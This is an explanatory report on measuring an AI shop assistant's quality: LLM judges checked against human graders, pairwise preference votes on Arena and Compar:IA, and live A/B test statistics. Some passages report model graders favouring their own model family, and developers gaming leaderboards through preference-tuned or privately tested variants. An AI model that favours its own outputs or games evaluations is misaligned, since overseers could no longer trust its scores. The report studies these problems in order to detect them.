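A very small human sample can also miss the grader's disagreements with people entirely. If the grader disagrees with people on 10% of outputs, there is a 21% chance that 15 human grades will include no disagreements, which would make the estimated correction zero and the interval far too narrow. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites research in which prediction-powered estimates sometimes did worse than ordinary methods when there were very few labels. Its software, evalstats, doesn't report statistics based on a model grader when there are fewer than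 15 human labels. That is a minimum for running the calculation, and a team whose result is close to a decision threshold will usually need many more.

### The alternative annotator test

Prediction-powered estimation keeps people involved in every evaluation. If a team wants to know whether it can instead replace one of its human graders with a model, it can use the statistical test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, ACL 2025).

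The test needs at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 examples. The team leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each example, whether the model or that person comes closer to the others' labels. Because a model costs much less than a person, the team allows it to be slightly worse, by a margin fixed in advance. The model passes if statistical tests show that, with this allowance, it matches or beats at least half of the people.

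This test helps show whether a model is a better choice than a human reviewer, which kappa can't. A kappa of 0.5 between a model and a reviewer looks poor, but the model may be the better choice if reviewers only reach 0.4 with one another. The test also produces an average advantage probability, the chance that the model's label is at least as good as a randomly chosen person's.

The shop would need three reviewers to supply 150 to 300 grades, which would cost about $1,300 to $2,600. If the transcripts are a random sample, the shop can reuse those grades in a prediction-powered estimate, taking the majority verdict for each transcript as the human grade.

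Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting them on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt. With up to 24 combinations to try, one could pass even if a typical model would not, so a team that picks a grader this way should confirm its choice on new examples. Adding examples to the prompt generally helped, but step-by-step reasoning and combining several models did not bring similar gains.

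A pass justifies using that model, with that prompt, in place of someone from that group on similar material. It is weak evidence of how the model compares with better-qualified people. If three members of the shop's customer service staff all overlook missing legal rights, a model that also overlooks them will agree closely with the staff.

Passing the test also doesn't guarantee a correct score. Suppose each reviewer's grades differ from the others' on 12% of transcripts, half the time too generous and half too strict, while the model's grades differ from theirs on 8%, always too generous. The model could pass the test easily and still inflate the pass rate by 8 points, because its errors wouldn't cancel out as the reviewers' mostly would.

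### How closely recent model graders match people

The case for model graders dates to 2023, when Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) notes that two people agreed with each other about as often. Professional work has been harder to grade.

GDPval's model grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, slightly less often than experts agreed with one another (71%). The grader was based on OpenAI's GPT-5 and agreed less closely with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to evidence that models favour their own answers. OpenAI also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't assess them reliably. The grader had no internet access, could run only Python and processed sounds other than speech poorly. A company that uses one developer's model to grade several developers'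 products should therefore check the grader's agreement with people separately for each product.

Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, used a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to grade the same tasks. Its verdicts matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%) on whether an AI's work was at least as good as the professional's. With so few comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 84%. The 72% figure isn't directly comparable with GDPval's 66%, which includes partial credit.

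The direction of the nine disagreements matters more than their number. If they split five to four, the success rate in that sample would be off by 3 percentage points, but if they all went the same way, it would be off by 28. Zeinali and colleagues use these verdicts to estimate dollar values, such as $72.27 of net value per task for the model GLM 5.2, so a grader that errs mostly in one direction would distort those estimates too.

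### From expert graders to model panels in GDPval-AA

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs them on GDPval's 220 public tasks, uses AI models to grade the work, and publishes the results as GDPval-AA. The graders compare two models' work with the models' identities hidden, and Artificial Analysis converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. On the standard Elo scale, a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss.

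*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the first version used a single grader, Gemini 3 Pro. In June 2026 the company replaced that grader with a rotating panel of three models and set the scale so that human experts' work rated about 1,000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. The current version, v2.1, instead sets the scale by fixing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600.

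Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that another test, AA-Briefcase, uses a panel of three graders to reduce bias towards work from a grader's own model or model family. A single grader decides each comparison, without a panel vote, and the company balances how often it uses each one. This spreads any favouritism across the ratings, but it can't remove an error that all three share, such as a preference for polished formatting.

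The ratings' confidence intervals are easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1,866 ± 26, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1,857 ± 25. On the standard scale, a 9-point lead would mean winning about 51% of comparisons, so it is right to read the intervals as a tie. But more comparisons by the same graders would narrow the intervals without bringing the ratings any closer to what experts would say.

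Developers also use these ratings to measure progress in training. *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen et al., 2026) reports that its training tasks raised a model's rating from 879 to 1,565. The graders' taste is unlikely to explain a gain that large. The paper also attributes a gain of 81 points, equivalent to winning about 61% of comparisons, to two improvements in how the tasks were built. A preference shared by the graders could more plausibly explain this smaller gain, so it would be worth having experts compare a random sample of the work.

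### RAND's comparison of grading methods

Making a model grader more elaborate may not improve it. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), compared five ways of getting a model to grade open-ended answers. The study tested each method against expert grades on argumentative essays, two sets of biology tasks and attempts to make models produce harmful content.

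Giving the model one complete rubric, the simplest method, worked best. It reduced the average distance from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline graders. Splitting the rubric into smaller criteria consistently gave worse results. Having software rewrite the prompt often added noise or tuned the grader too closely to artificial practice data.

Finer grading scales may not help either. In ELITR-Bench, a test described in *Conversation-as-Data RAG*, GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10, but a comparison with human scores showed that it could reliably distinguish only three levels of quality.

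In several cases the single-rubric grader matched or beat people without subject expertise, at less than a thousandth of the cost. RAND therefore recommends using model graders to replace or supplement non-experts in large evaluations. But the human comparison was a small pilot, and Dev and colleagues still advise checking a grader against domain experts before using it. Their main measure, the average size of the errors, also doesn't show whether the errors cancel out. A grader that is always 5 points too generous gets the same result as one that is sometimes 5 points too generous and sometimes 5 points too harsh.

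### Student projects marked up to 48 points lower

The clearest recent example of a large one-sided shift comes from a university statistics course. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven models mark 56 student projects that teaching assistants had already marked out of 100.

| Model grader | Average difference from teaching assistants | Correlation with their marks |
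|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −26.9 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | −6.3 | 0.46 |

Opus 5.5's ranking of the projects was closest to the teaching assistants' ranking, but its marks were 41 points lower on average. Haiku 4.5 had the smallest average difference and the weakest correlation. Correlation matters more for a tuned correction, since a constant shift is easy to subtract. By the n/(1 − r²) rule, 100 human marks combined with Opus 5.5's marks would be worth about 221 human marks alone, compared with about 127 when combined with Haiku 4.5's.

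The teaching assistants' grades weren't necessarily right. They may have been lenient with students who were still learning. The models used a slightly different rubric and had no record of whether each project's code ran. A correction would make the models' average match the teaching assistants' standard, which helps only if the course wants that standard.

All seven models marked the students' projects lower than the teaching assistants had. Checking whether the models agreed with one another wouldn't have exposed this problem. When they marked projects written by AI, six of the seven ranked the work similarly, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.99.

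A human sample with few serious errors may also fail to show which errors a grader misses. Alexander took one AI-written project that averaged 95% and planted seven faults in it, one at a time. Six graders gave the version with invented data 0, but Haiku 4.5 still gave it 100%. None of the other six faults lowered the average by more than 5 points, and a wrong main finding lowered it by only 3. This was a single project, but a team can run the same test on its own grader in an afternoon.

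### When to cut back human grading and when to add more

A team can cut back on human grading when additional grades are unlikely to change its decision. The shop's corrected pass rate is between 68% and 80%. If the shop requires 65% to keep the assistant running, it can stop grading. If it requires 75%, people should keep grading because the interval includes rates on both sides of the threshold.

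The shop should keep reviewing some transcripts after it cuts back, because otherwise nobody would notice if the grader got worse. Suppose it continues with 50 random transcripts a month, at a cost of about $440. If the grader still disagrees with the reviewer on 10% of transcripts, only about 2.5% of months will have 10 or more disagreements. If the rate has risen to 25%, 84% of months will. It is therefore reasonable to grade another 100 or more transcripts when a month has at least 10 disagreements. The shop should also check how many disagreements are wrong passes and how many are wrong failures, since five wrong passes and no wrong failures would inflate that month's score by 10 points.

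Some changes call for more human grading without waiting for the monthly sample:

- A new version of the assistant needs its own human sample, because the grader may make different errors on its answers. This matters most when the assistant and the grader come from the same developer.
- A new refund policy or product range can introduce cases that the old sample didn't include.
- A close comparison needs more human grades from both systems, since the grader's bias may be larger than the gap.

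Changing the grader takes less work. If the assistant hasn't changed, the shop can run the new grading model or prompt on the transcripts people have already graded and recalculate the correction. Ali and colleagues recommend storing the grader's prompt, its model version and the human-graded examples together, which makes this possible. If the shop tunes the prompt on those 100 transcripts, though, it will need a fresh sample for the final check.

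## Side-by-side preference tests

A corrected pass rate measures how often the shop's assistant handles refunds properly, but not which tone customers prefer. To find that out, the shop can show people two replies to the same request and ask them to pick one. Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks AI models this way, and its published votes show much of what can go wrong.

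### Setting up a fair comparison

Suppose the shop wants to know whether people prefer a less formal version of its assistant. It should draw requests at random from recent conversations, because staff who invent requests may leave out the angry, confused and misspelt ones. It should also limit how often very common requests appear, since a hundred votes on the same greeting add little. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter that keeps only some of the votes on the most frequent prompts and removes about 10% of all votes.

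Both versions should get the same customer record, conversation history and settings, and the shop should use the first reply from each. Regenerating a clumsy reply for only one version makes the test unfair. Long conversations are hard to compare because the customer responds differently to each version's replies, and the conversations diverge. It is simpler to stop a real conversation at one point and compare the next reply from each version.

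The shop should randomise which reply appears on the left. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) found that position made no detectable difference on Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government, where the answer labelled A won 49.94% of decisive votes. But Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports a bias towards the left-hand answer when Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons in 2026. Models from the same company as the earlier replies in the chat also had an advantage. Arena now corrects for both, but randomising takes no extra effort and is more reliable than a later correction.

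Raters shouldn't know which version wrote which reply. Arena reveals models' names only after the vote, and LMArena discards conversations in which users try to make a model identify itself.

Raters also need a "no difference" option, or they will guess. Suppose the new tone wins 420 of 1,000 comparisons, loses 360 and ties 220 (illustrative figures). Its win rate is 53.0% if a tie counts as half a win and 53.8% if the shop drops the ties. The shop should choose the rule before it sees the votes. It should also report the ties, since raters had no preference in about a fifth of the comparisons. A "both are bad" button lets raters record that neither option is good enough, which a preference alone can't show.

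Finally, each rater should give a reason in a few words, and the shop should set aside comparisons in which the friendlier reply also promised a larger refund.

### Why a narrow win takes 4,900 votes

A test needs enough votes to distinguish a real preference from chance. To detect a true win rate of p with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the number of decisive votes is about

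n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

For p = 0.52, the numerator is about 1.96 and the denominator is 0.0004, so n is about 4,900. The costs below assume one to two minutes per vote at $50 an hour, as before.

| True win rate | Decisive votes needed | Cost with recruited raters |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | $4,100–$8,200 |
| 53% | 2,200 | $1,800–$3,700 |
| 55% | 780 | $650–$1,300 |
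| 60% | 190 | $160–$320 |
| 70% | 47 | $40–$80 |

Ties raise the cost of the test. If a fifth of comparisons end in a tie and the shop drops them, it needs about 6,100 comparisons to get 4,900 decisive votes. Before paying for that many, it should ask whether a 52% win rate would change its decision. The shop can reverse a change of tone within minutes, so a test that can detect a 55% win rate is probably enough.

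The formula assumes that the votes are independent, and repeated votes by one person are not. Someone who dislikes emoji will vote against them every time, so that person's fiftieth vote says little about other customers. If each person casts m votes, and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same person, then n votes are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. Take ρ = 0.05 as an illustration. If 980 people cast five votes each, their 4,900 votes are worth about 4,080. If 100 people cast 49 each, the same number of votes is worth only about 1,440. However long those 100 people went on voting, they could never supply the equivalent of more than 2,000 independent votes.

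Public sites depend heavily on repeat voters. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) report in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of the 1.26 million Arena votes they studied. Arena derived these identifiers from network addresses, so they only roughly match individual people. Compar:IA's public data has no voter identifiers, so Zilinskas and colleagues couldn't test how much repeated votes affect their results, and their confidence intervals may be too narrow.

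The shop can avoid most of this problem by limiting each rater to five or ten votes. If it already has uneven data, it can calculate a win rate for each person and treat people rather than votes as the sample. It should take the same care with requests, because 4,900 votes on 50 requests mostly show which version handles those 50 better.

### Recruited raters and volunteers

On Arena, a visitor types a request, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes. The site doesn't have to pay raters, and the voters know what they wanted because they wrote the request. But the operator can't choose the requests, and a visitor can vote without reading either answer.

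Recruited raters cost money and have to imagine being the customer with the broken kettle, but the shop can choose the requests, recruit people who shop online, collect reasons and include an occasional comparison with an obvious winner to catch raters who aren't reading. It could also ask its own customers to rate responses. Arena's voters may have very different tastes from people returning a kettle, so a high rank there is weak evidence of how well the shop's assistant would suit its customers.

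Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate expected if voters had picked between two answers at random. The company recruits graders for AI developers, so it has an interest in finding volunteers unreliable. Arena's votes can't be purely random, because Chen and her colleagues found that the stronger model won about two-thirds of decisive votes between models with clearly different ratings, though a single vote may still be very weak evidence of which model is better.

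Careless voting can affect a ranking even when votes are informative on average. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites a case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

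### From pairwise votes to one score

With two versions, a win rate is enough. With ten, there are 45 possible pairs, and few teams could afford to test each one thoroughly. The Bradley–Terry model combines votes from many pairs into one score per system. If systems A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the probability that A wins a decisive vote is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Suppose A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.5. The gap is 0.4, so A should beat B 1 / (1 + e^−0.4), or about 60%, of the time. If B leads C by 0.4, A leads C by 0.8 and should beat C about 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

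Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely, so a win against a strong opponent raises a score more than a win against a weak one. Only the gaps between scores matter, so a leaderboard can shift and stretch the scale. Compar:IA multiplies each score by about 174 and adds 1,000, which turns a gap of 0.4 into about 70 points on the Elo scale. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for ties. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, according to Huang and colleagues.

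### Closely related versions

One score per system is least reliable for comparing a new version with the old one, which is often the comparison developers care about most. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that contests between related models were more one-sided than their scores implied. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against the same other models implied a win rate of only 60.3%.

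This is probably because near-copies differ in only a few details. If two versions of the shop's assistant give the same reply, except that one adds the delivery date, most people who notice the difference will prefer the reply with the date. If the two assistants are completely different, some people will prefer the reply with the date while others prefer a shorter or warmer one, so the votes split more evenly.

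Bakshi and colleagues measure the effect by multiplying the score gap by a factor k:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (s_A − s_B)

Relative to k = 1 for unrelated models, the estimates are 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 shows a similar pattern, but its estimates are less certain.

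Correcting for k hardly changes the order of the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. A correction learned on old votes also brought no clear improvement in the odds when the researchers applied it to new releases. A developer who wants to know how often the new version beats the old one should therefore compare them directly. This is how the typical (root-mean-square) error shrank in the researchers' simulations:

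| Votes for the new version | All against the old version | Against unrelated models, using scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 points | 5.8 points |
| 300 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 3,000 | 0.9 points | 2.7 points |

About 260 direct votes reduce the typical error to 3 points. Votes against other opponents leave a bias of about 2.5 points, no matter how many the developer collects.

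The figure of 260 is consistent with the 4,900 above because a large preference takes fewer votes to detect than a small one. With 260 votes, the typical error of 3 points gives a 95% margin of about 6. If the new version wins 65% of the votes, the interval runs from 59% to 71%, which is ample evidence that people prefer it. If it wins 52%, the interval runs from 46% to 58%, so the test doesn't show which version people prefer.

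### Bold text, length and varied vocabulary

People may vote for how an answer looks as well as what it says. Zilinskas and colleagues examined this in 137,293 decisive French-language votes from Compar:IA. They reconstructed the text each voter had seen and added measures of formatting, length and language to a Bradley–Terry model. Their results show how an answer's odds of winning change when it exceeds its rival on a feature by one standard deviation of the difference between paired answers. The last column converts those odds into a win rate for two otherwise evenly matched answers.

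| Feature | Change in odds of winning | Win rate from an even match |
|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Lists | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |

These effects are small for a single vote but large enough to decide a close test. If bold text sways voters, a team that pays for 4,900 votes to confirm a 52% win could be measuring a preference for bold text.

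Style features are hard to separate because long answers also tend to have more headings, lists and bold text. Bold text raised the odds by 27% when tested without other style features, by 19% when the researchers included other formatting, and by 11% when they also added length and language. Vocabulary was easier to isolate because they measured it as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, which has almost no relation to an answer's total length.

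Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. It raised the odds by 15.8% when people voted after a single exchange, but by 3.1% after two or more. People who keep talking may pay more attention to substance, or they may have started with different questions. About 89% of the votes followed a single exchange, so the ranking mostly reflects first impressions.

### Whether to adjust for style

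A leaderboard can estimate the effect of style and subtract it. For one feature, the adjusted model is

log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + γ × (style of A − style of B)

where γ is the estimated effect of that feature. Compar:IA makes this adjustment by default, and it can change the ranking dramatically. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 was 47th on the raw ranking and first on the adjusted one, while Mistral Medium 2508 fell from second to 28th.

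The argument for adjusting for formatting is that a developer can easily add bold text and lists to every answer without making any of them more accurate. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena that differed from the one it released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer.

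However, readers may have good reasons to like formatting and longer answers. Headings help people find things, and a longer answer may be more complete. Some of the Compar:IA results fit this view. Code blocks raised an answer's odds of winning by 13% on coding requests but lowered them by 6% on writing requests. Extra length helped short answers far more (44.6%) than long ones (6.3%), as expected if voters were rewarding completeness. But the researchers sorted requests by task using keyword rules they hadn't validated, so the code-block result is only suggestive.

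Zilinskas and colleagues also checked whether adjusted rankings agree better with tests of ability that don't depend on votes, and found no sign that they do. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with each of the seven tests, including from 0.717 to 0.703 for a broad index of model capabilities, but every difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. The right adjustment may also depend on the kind of request. In August 2025 LMArena stopped adjusting its ranking of search tools by default because style affected those votes differently.

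Whether a product team should adjust for style depends on whether style is part of the decision. The shop is testing a change of tone, so adjusting for style could remove the effect it wants to measure. If it were choosing an underlying model and planned to set the format anyway, it could instruct both models to use the same layout and compare the results. That works better than a statistical adjustment, which can't cleanly separate features that usually occur together.

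### Voters' rising standards

Voters' standards can change even when the models don't. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of fixed model versions. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

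The rise persisted when Chen and colleagues controlled for the kind of request, changes to the website and who was voting. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher on their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. People had probably become used to better AI. The data include no text from the prompts or answers, so the researchers could control only for recorded features such as language and difficulty.

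Preferences between the two answers were steadier than satisfaction scores. In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, although it had fallen in the first months of data, when there were few votes. Win rates measured months apart are therefore easier to compare than satisfaction scores.

If the shop's "both are bad" rate rises from 12% to 17% in six months (illustrative figures), the cause may be stricter raters rather than a worse assistant. The shop can check by mixing some saved replies from the old version into each round. If those replies also get harsher verdicts than before, the raters have become stricter. Chen and her colleagues tested a similar correction, based on the trend in votes on other pairs, on 18 models. It cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

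### How two votes can change the top rank

Huang and colleagues searched a set of 57,477 Arena votes for the few that most influenced the ranking. Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the set, changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another.

In both votes, the second-place version lost to a much lower-ranked model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Under Bradley–Terry, the less likely a result is, the more it affects a model's score. If a model is expected to beat a weak opponent 95% of the time, losing to that opponent lowers its score almost twice as much as losing to an equal. One careless vote can therefore count for more than an ordinary vote between two leading models.

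This doesn't mean the whole ranking is arbitrary, because the top two models were almost tied and the researchers deliberately looked for the most damaging votes. In basketball rankings, 17 of 109,892 NBA games were also enough to change the leader. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that random changes barely affected the Arena ranking, but reversing three well-chosen votes changed the leader. Moving one model above another by more than their confidence intervals took about 13 times as many changes on average. Treating models with overlapping intervals as tied is safer than relying on which one is first.

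The MT-Bench ranking was much more robust. Huang and her colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human votes, or 2.74%, to change the leader. They suggest that its expert raters and carefully written questions helped. This is some evidence that recruited raters produce more stable rankings, but MT-Bench compared only six models, and a model with a large lead is hard to displace whoever votes.

### Private variants and selective publication

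Even honest, careful votes give a misleading score if a developer can enter many times and publish only the best result. In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena let some companies privately test several unreleased variants of a model. They counted 27 from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also had models on Arena, as the paper discloses.

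Suppose the 27 variants had been equally good and each had received 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Each score would have a standard error of about 6 Elo points, and the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average, or roughly 13 points. With 1,000 votes each, the highest would be about 22 points too high.

Arena replied that its own analysis put the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. It also argued that helping developers find their best model is a benefit, and that any developer could test variants. Willison objected that this missed the main point, which is that if companies can quietly withdraw the variants that do badly, the public never sees those scores and companies have a reason to keep testing more.

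The two sides also disagreed about who benefits from the votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, and fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena answered that open models accounted for 40.9%. Most of that gap comes from definitions. The paper counts models with downloadable weights separately, at 29.7%, and adding them to the fully open-source models gives 38.6%.

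Access to the data could help a developer tailor a model to Arena's voters. In the paper's experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. As Arena pointed out, an AI model judged that test, so the result doesn't show how much human votes would change.

The paper made five recommendations: publish every score, limit private variants to perhaps three at a time, retire open and proprietary models at equal rates, show models to voters more fairly, and list every retired model. Arena has adopted some of this. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) commits it to a public list of retired models. Arena also labels a score "preliminary" if its votes predate the model's release, until enough new votes arrive. But developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its test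 is complete.

A company can make the same mistake with its own tests. Suppose the shop writes ten new prompts for its assistant and compares each with the current one, using 200 votes per comparison. Even if all ten are only as good as the current prompt, the most successful will win about 55% of its votes on average. The shop should record all ten results and test the winner against the current prompt again, with new requests and new raters, before concluding that it is better.

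## A/B tests on live users

Side-by-side votes can show which tone people prefer when they see two replies together, but not whether customers who get the new tone are more likely to finish their refund. For that, the shop has to give each version to different customers and compare what happens. To run a live A/B test, a team:

1. puts both versions through its safety and offline checks
2. writes down what it expects to change and why
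3. chooses one main measure, and a few others that must not get worse
4. assigns users to the versions at random
5. fixes the number of users and the length of the test
6. compares the groups when the test is over
7. decides by the rule it set beforehand

### Setting up the test

Offline checks come first because every failure they miss reaches a customer. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends offline tests for failures a team already knows about, and live tests and monitoring for new ones. It also suggests running the same automatic checks in both settings. If the shop's assistant refunds the right amount in 99% of offline tasks but only 94% of live conversations, the offline tasks probably don't resemble what customers ask.

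The hypothesis should be specific, for example that customers will complete more requests because they find the less formal questions easier to answer. Without a specific hypothesis, the shop may be tempted to search the results for anything that improved. If it checked 20 independent measures of two equally good versions, there would be a 64% chance that at least one showed a significant difference at the 5% level.

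The main measure could be the share of customers whose request the shop resolves within a week, based on payments system records rather than the assistant's messages. The shop could also track measures that should not get worse, often called guardrails, such as the share of customers who write in again and the share of refunds that break the policy. It has to decide before the test how much worse each guardrail can get.

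The shop should randomise by user, not by request. If each request went to a random version, one customer might get a chatty greeting followed by a stiff reply, and the shop couldn't tell which version had brought that customer back a week later. The shop should also analyse the results by user. Suppose 2,400 customers send four requests each, and the results of two requests from the same customer have a correlation of 0.3 (illustrative figures). By the formula for repeated votes, those 9,600 requests give only as much information as about 5,050 independent ones.

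Before looking at outcomes, the team should check that the groups are the size it planned. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement Capabilities* (2024) gives the example of a test with 1,050,000 users in one group and 950,000 in the other, which is far too uneven to be chance. With an AI assistant, this could happen if one version is slower and impatient users leave before the system records them. The remaining users would be more patient than average, which could make the slow version look better than it is.

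### How many users a test needs

For a measure that is either yes or no for each user, the number of users per group is approximately

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

where p is the current rate and δ is the smallest change the team wants to detect. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, explain where the 16 comes from. The difference between two groups has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). To have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level, the true change must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives a factor of 2 × 2.8², or 15.7, which they round up.

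The table applies the formula to the shop, assuming for illustration that 5,000 different customers use the assistant each week. The test should run for whole weeks, since weekend customers may differ from weekday ones.

| Current rate | Change to detect | Users per group | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% complete their request | 5 points | 1,500 | 1 |
| 60% complete their request | 2 points | 9,600 | 4 |
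| 60% complete their request | 1 point | 38,400 | 16 |
| 12% write in again | 1 point | 16,900 | 7 |

The last row is a guardrail, and testing it takes more users than detecting a 2-point change in the main measure. Suppose the shop can accept a rise of at most 1 point in the share of customers who write in again. It stops the test at 9,600 users per group, when 12.0% have written in again with the old version and 12.3% with the new one. The difference isn't significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 1.2, so the shop hasn't ruled out an unacceptable rise. It should calculate n for every measure before the test and use the largest.

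Tests on large platforms can detect much smaller changes. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes experiments at an online retailer, each with between 30,000 and 13 million subjects. Assuming a 60% completion rate and groups of equal size, the smallest experiment could detect a change of about 1.6 percentage points and the largest a change of about 0.08.

A test with too few users can miss real improvements and overstate the ones it finds. If the new tone truly adds 1 point, a test with 9,600 of the shop's customers per group has only a 29% chance of a significant result. The measured gain must be at least 1.4 points to be significant, so every apparent success will overstate the benefit.

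Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which 3 of 82 visitors to a web page took the desired action, compared with 12 of 75 for a new design. The website reported a 337% improvement. Detecting a 10% relative improvement would have required about 41,600 visitors per group. Kohavi and colleagues had never seen a gain close to 337% in tens of thousands of tests, and they put the chance of a false positive at 63%, even on optimistic assumptions.

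A significant result can also be wrong in a well-sized test, because most ideas don't work. About 10% of tested ideas succeeded at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, according to figures collected by Kohavi and colleagues. Of 1,000 such ideas, 100 work, and tests with 80% power find 80 of them. Of the 900 that don't work, 2.5%, or about 22, look like improvements by chance. So roughly 22% of the apparent successes are false. A team that gets a surprising result should repeat the test before building on it.

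### Why stopping early produces false wins

The 5% significance level assumes that the team looks at the result once. Many teams instead watch a dashboard and stop the test as soon as the p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the versions were equally good) falls below 5%. Each extra look makes it more likely that a random difference will pass the threshold, and stopping when it does prevents later data from correcting the error.

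Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how quickly the error grows when there is no real difference between two treatments:

| Looks at the data | False positives at a 5% threshold | Threshold that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Miller, in *How Not To Run an A/B Test* (2010), found a false positive rate of 26.1% when results were checked for significance after each of 150 observations. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh note in *Always Valid Inference* (2015) that the rate eventually reaches 100% if the test has no length limit.

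Ending a test early because the versions look much the same also causes errors. Zhou, Kroehl and colleagues (2023) simulated this rule for a cable company in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*. With 20 looks at the data, the chance of detecting a real difference fell from about 80% to about 30%.

### Sequential tests

The simplest solution is to choose the sample size in advance and wait until the test reaches it. A sequential test lets the team look earlier but requires stronger evidence to stop. In a group sequential test, the team plans a fixed number of looks and a threshold for each. Pocock's method uses the same strict threshold every time. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires very strong evidence at the first looks and close to the ordinary level at the last. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the O'Brien–Fleming method kept false positives near 5%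 even with 20 looks. However, a test that never stops early needs about 5% to 9% more users than one with a fixed sample size, which would raise the shop's 9,600 per group to between 10,100 and 10,500.

Johari and colleagues offer a method that doesn't require a team to plan when it will look at the results. After each observation, software calculates how much more likely the data are under a range of possible effects than under no effect. The team may stop when this ratio reaches 20. If the versions are equally good, the ratio's expected value stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%, however often the team looks.

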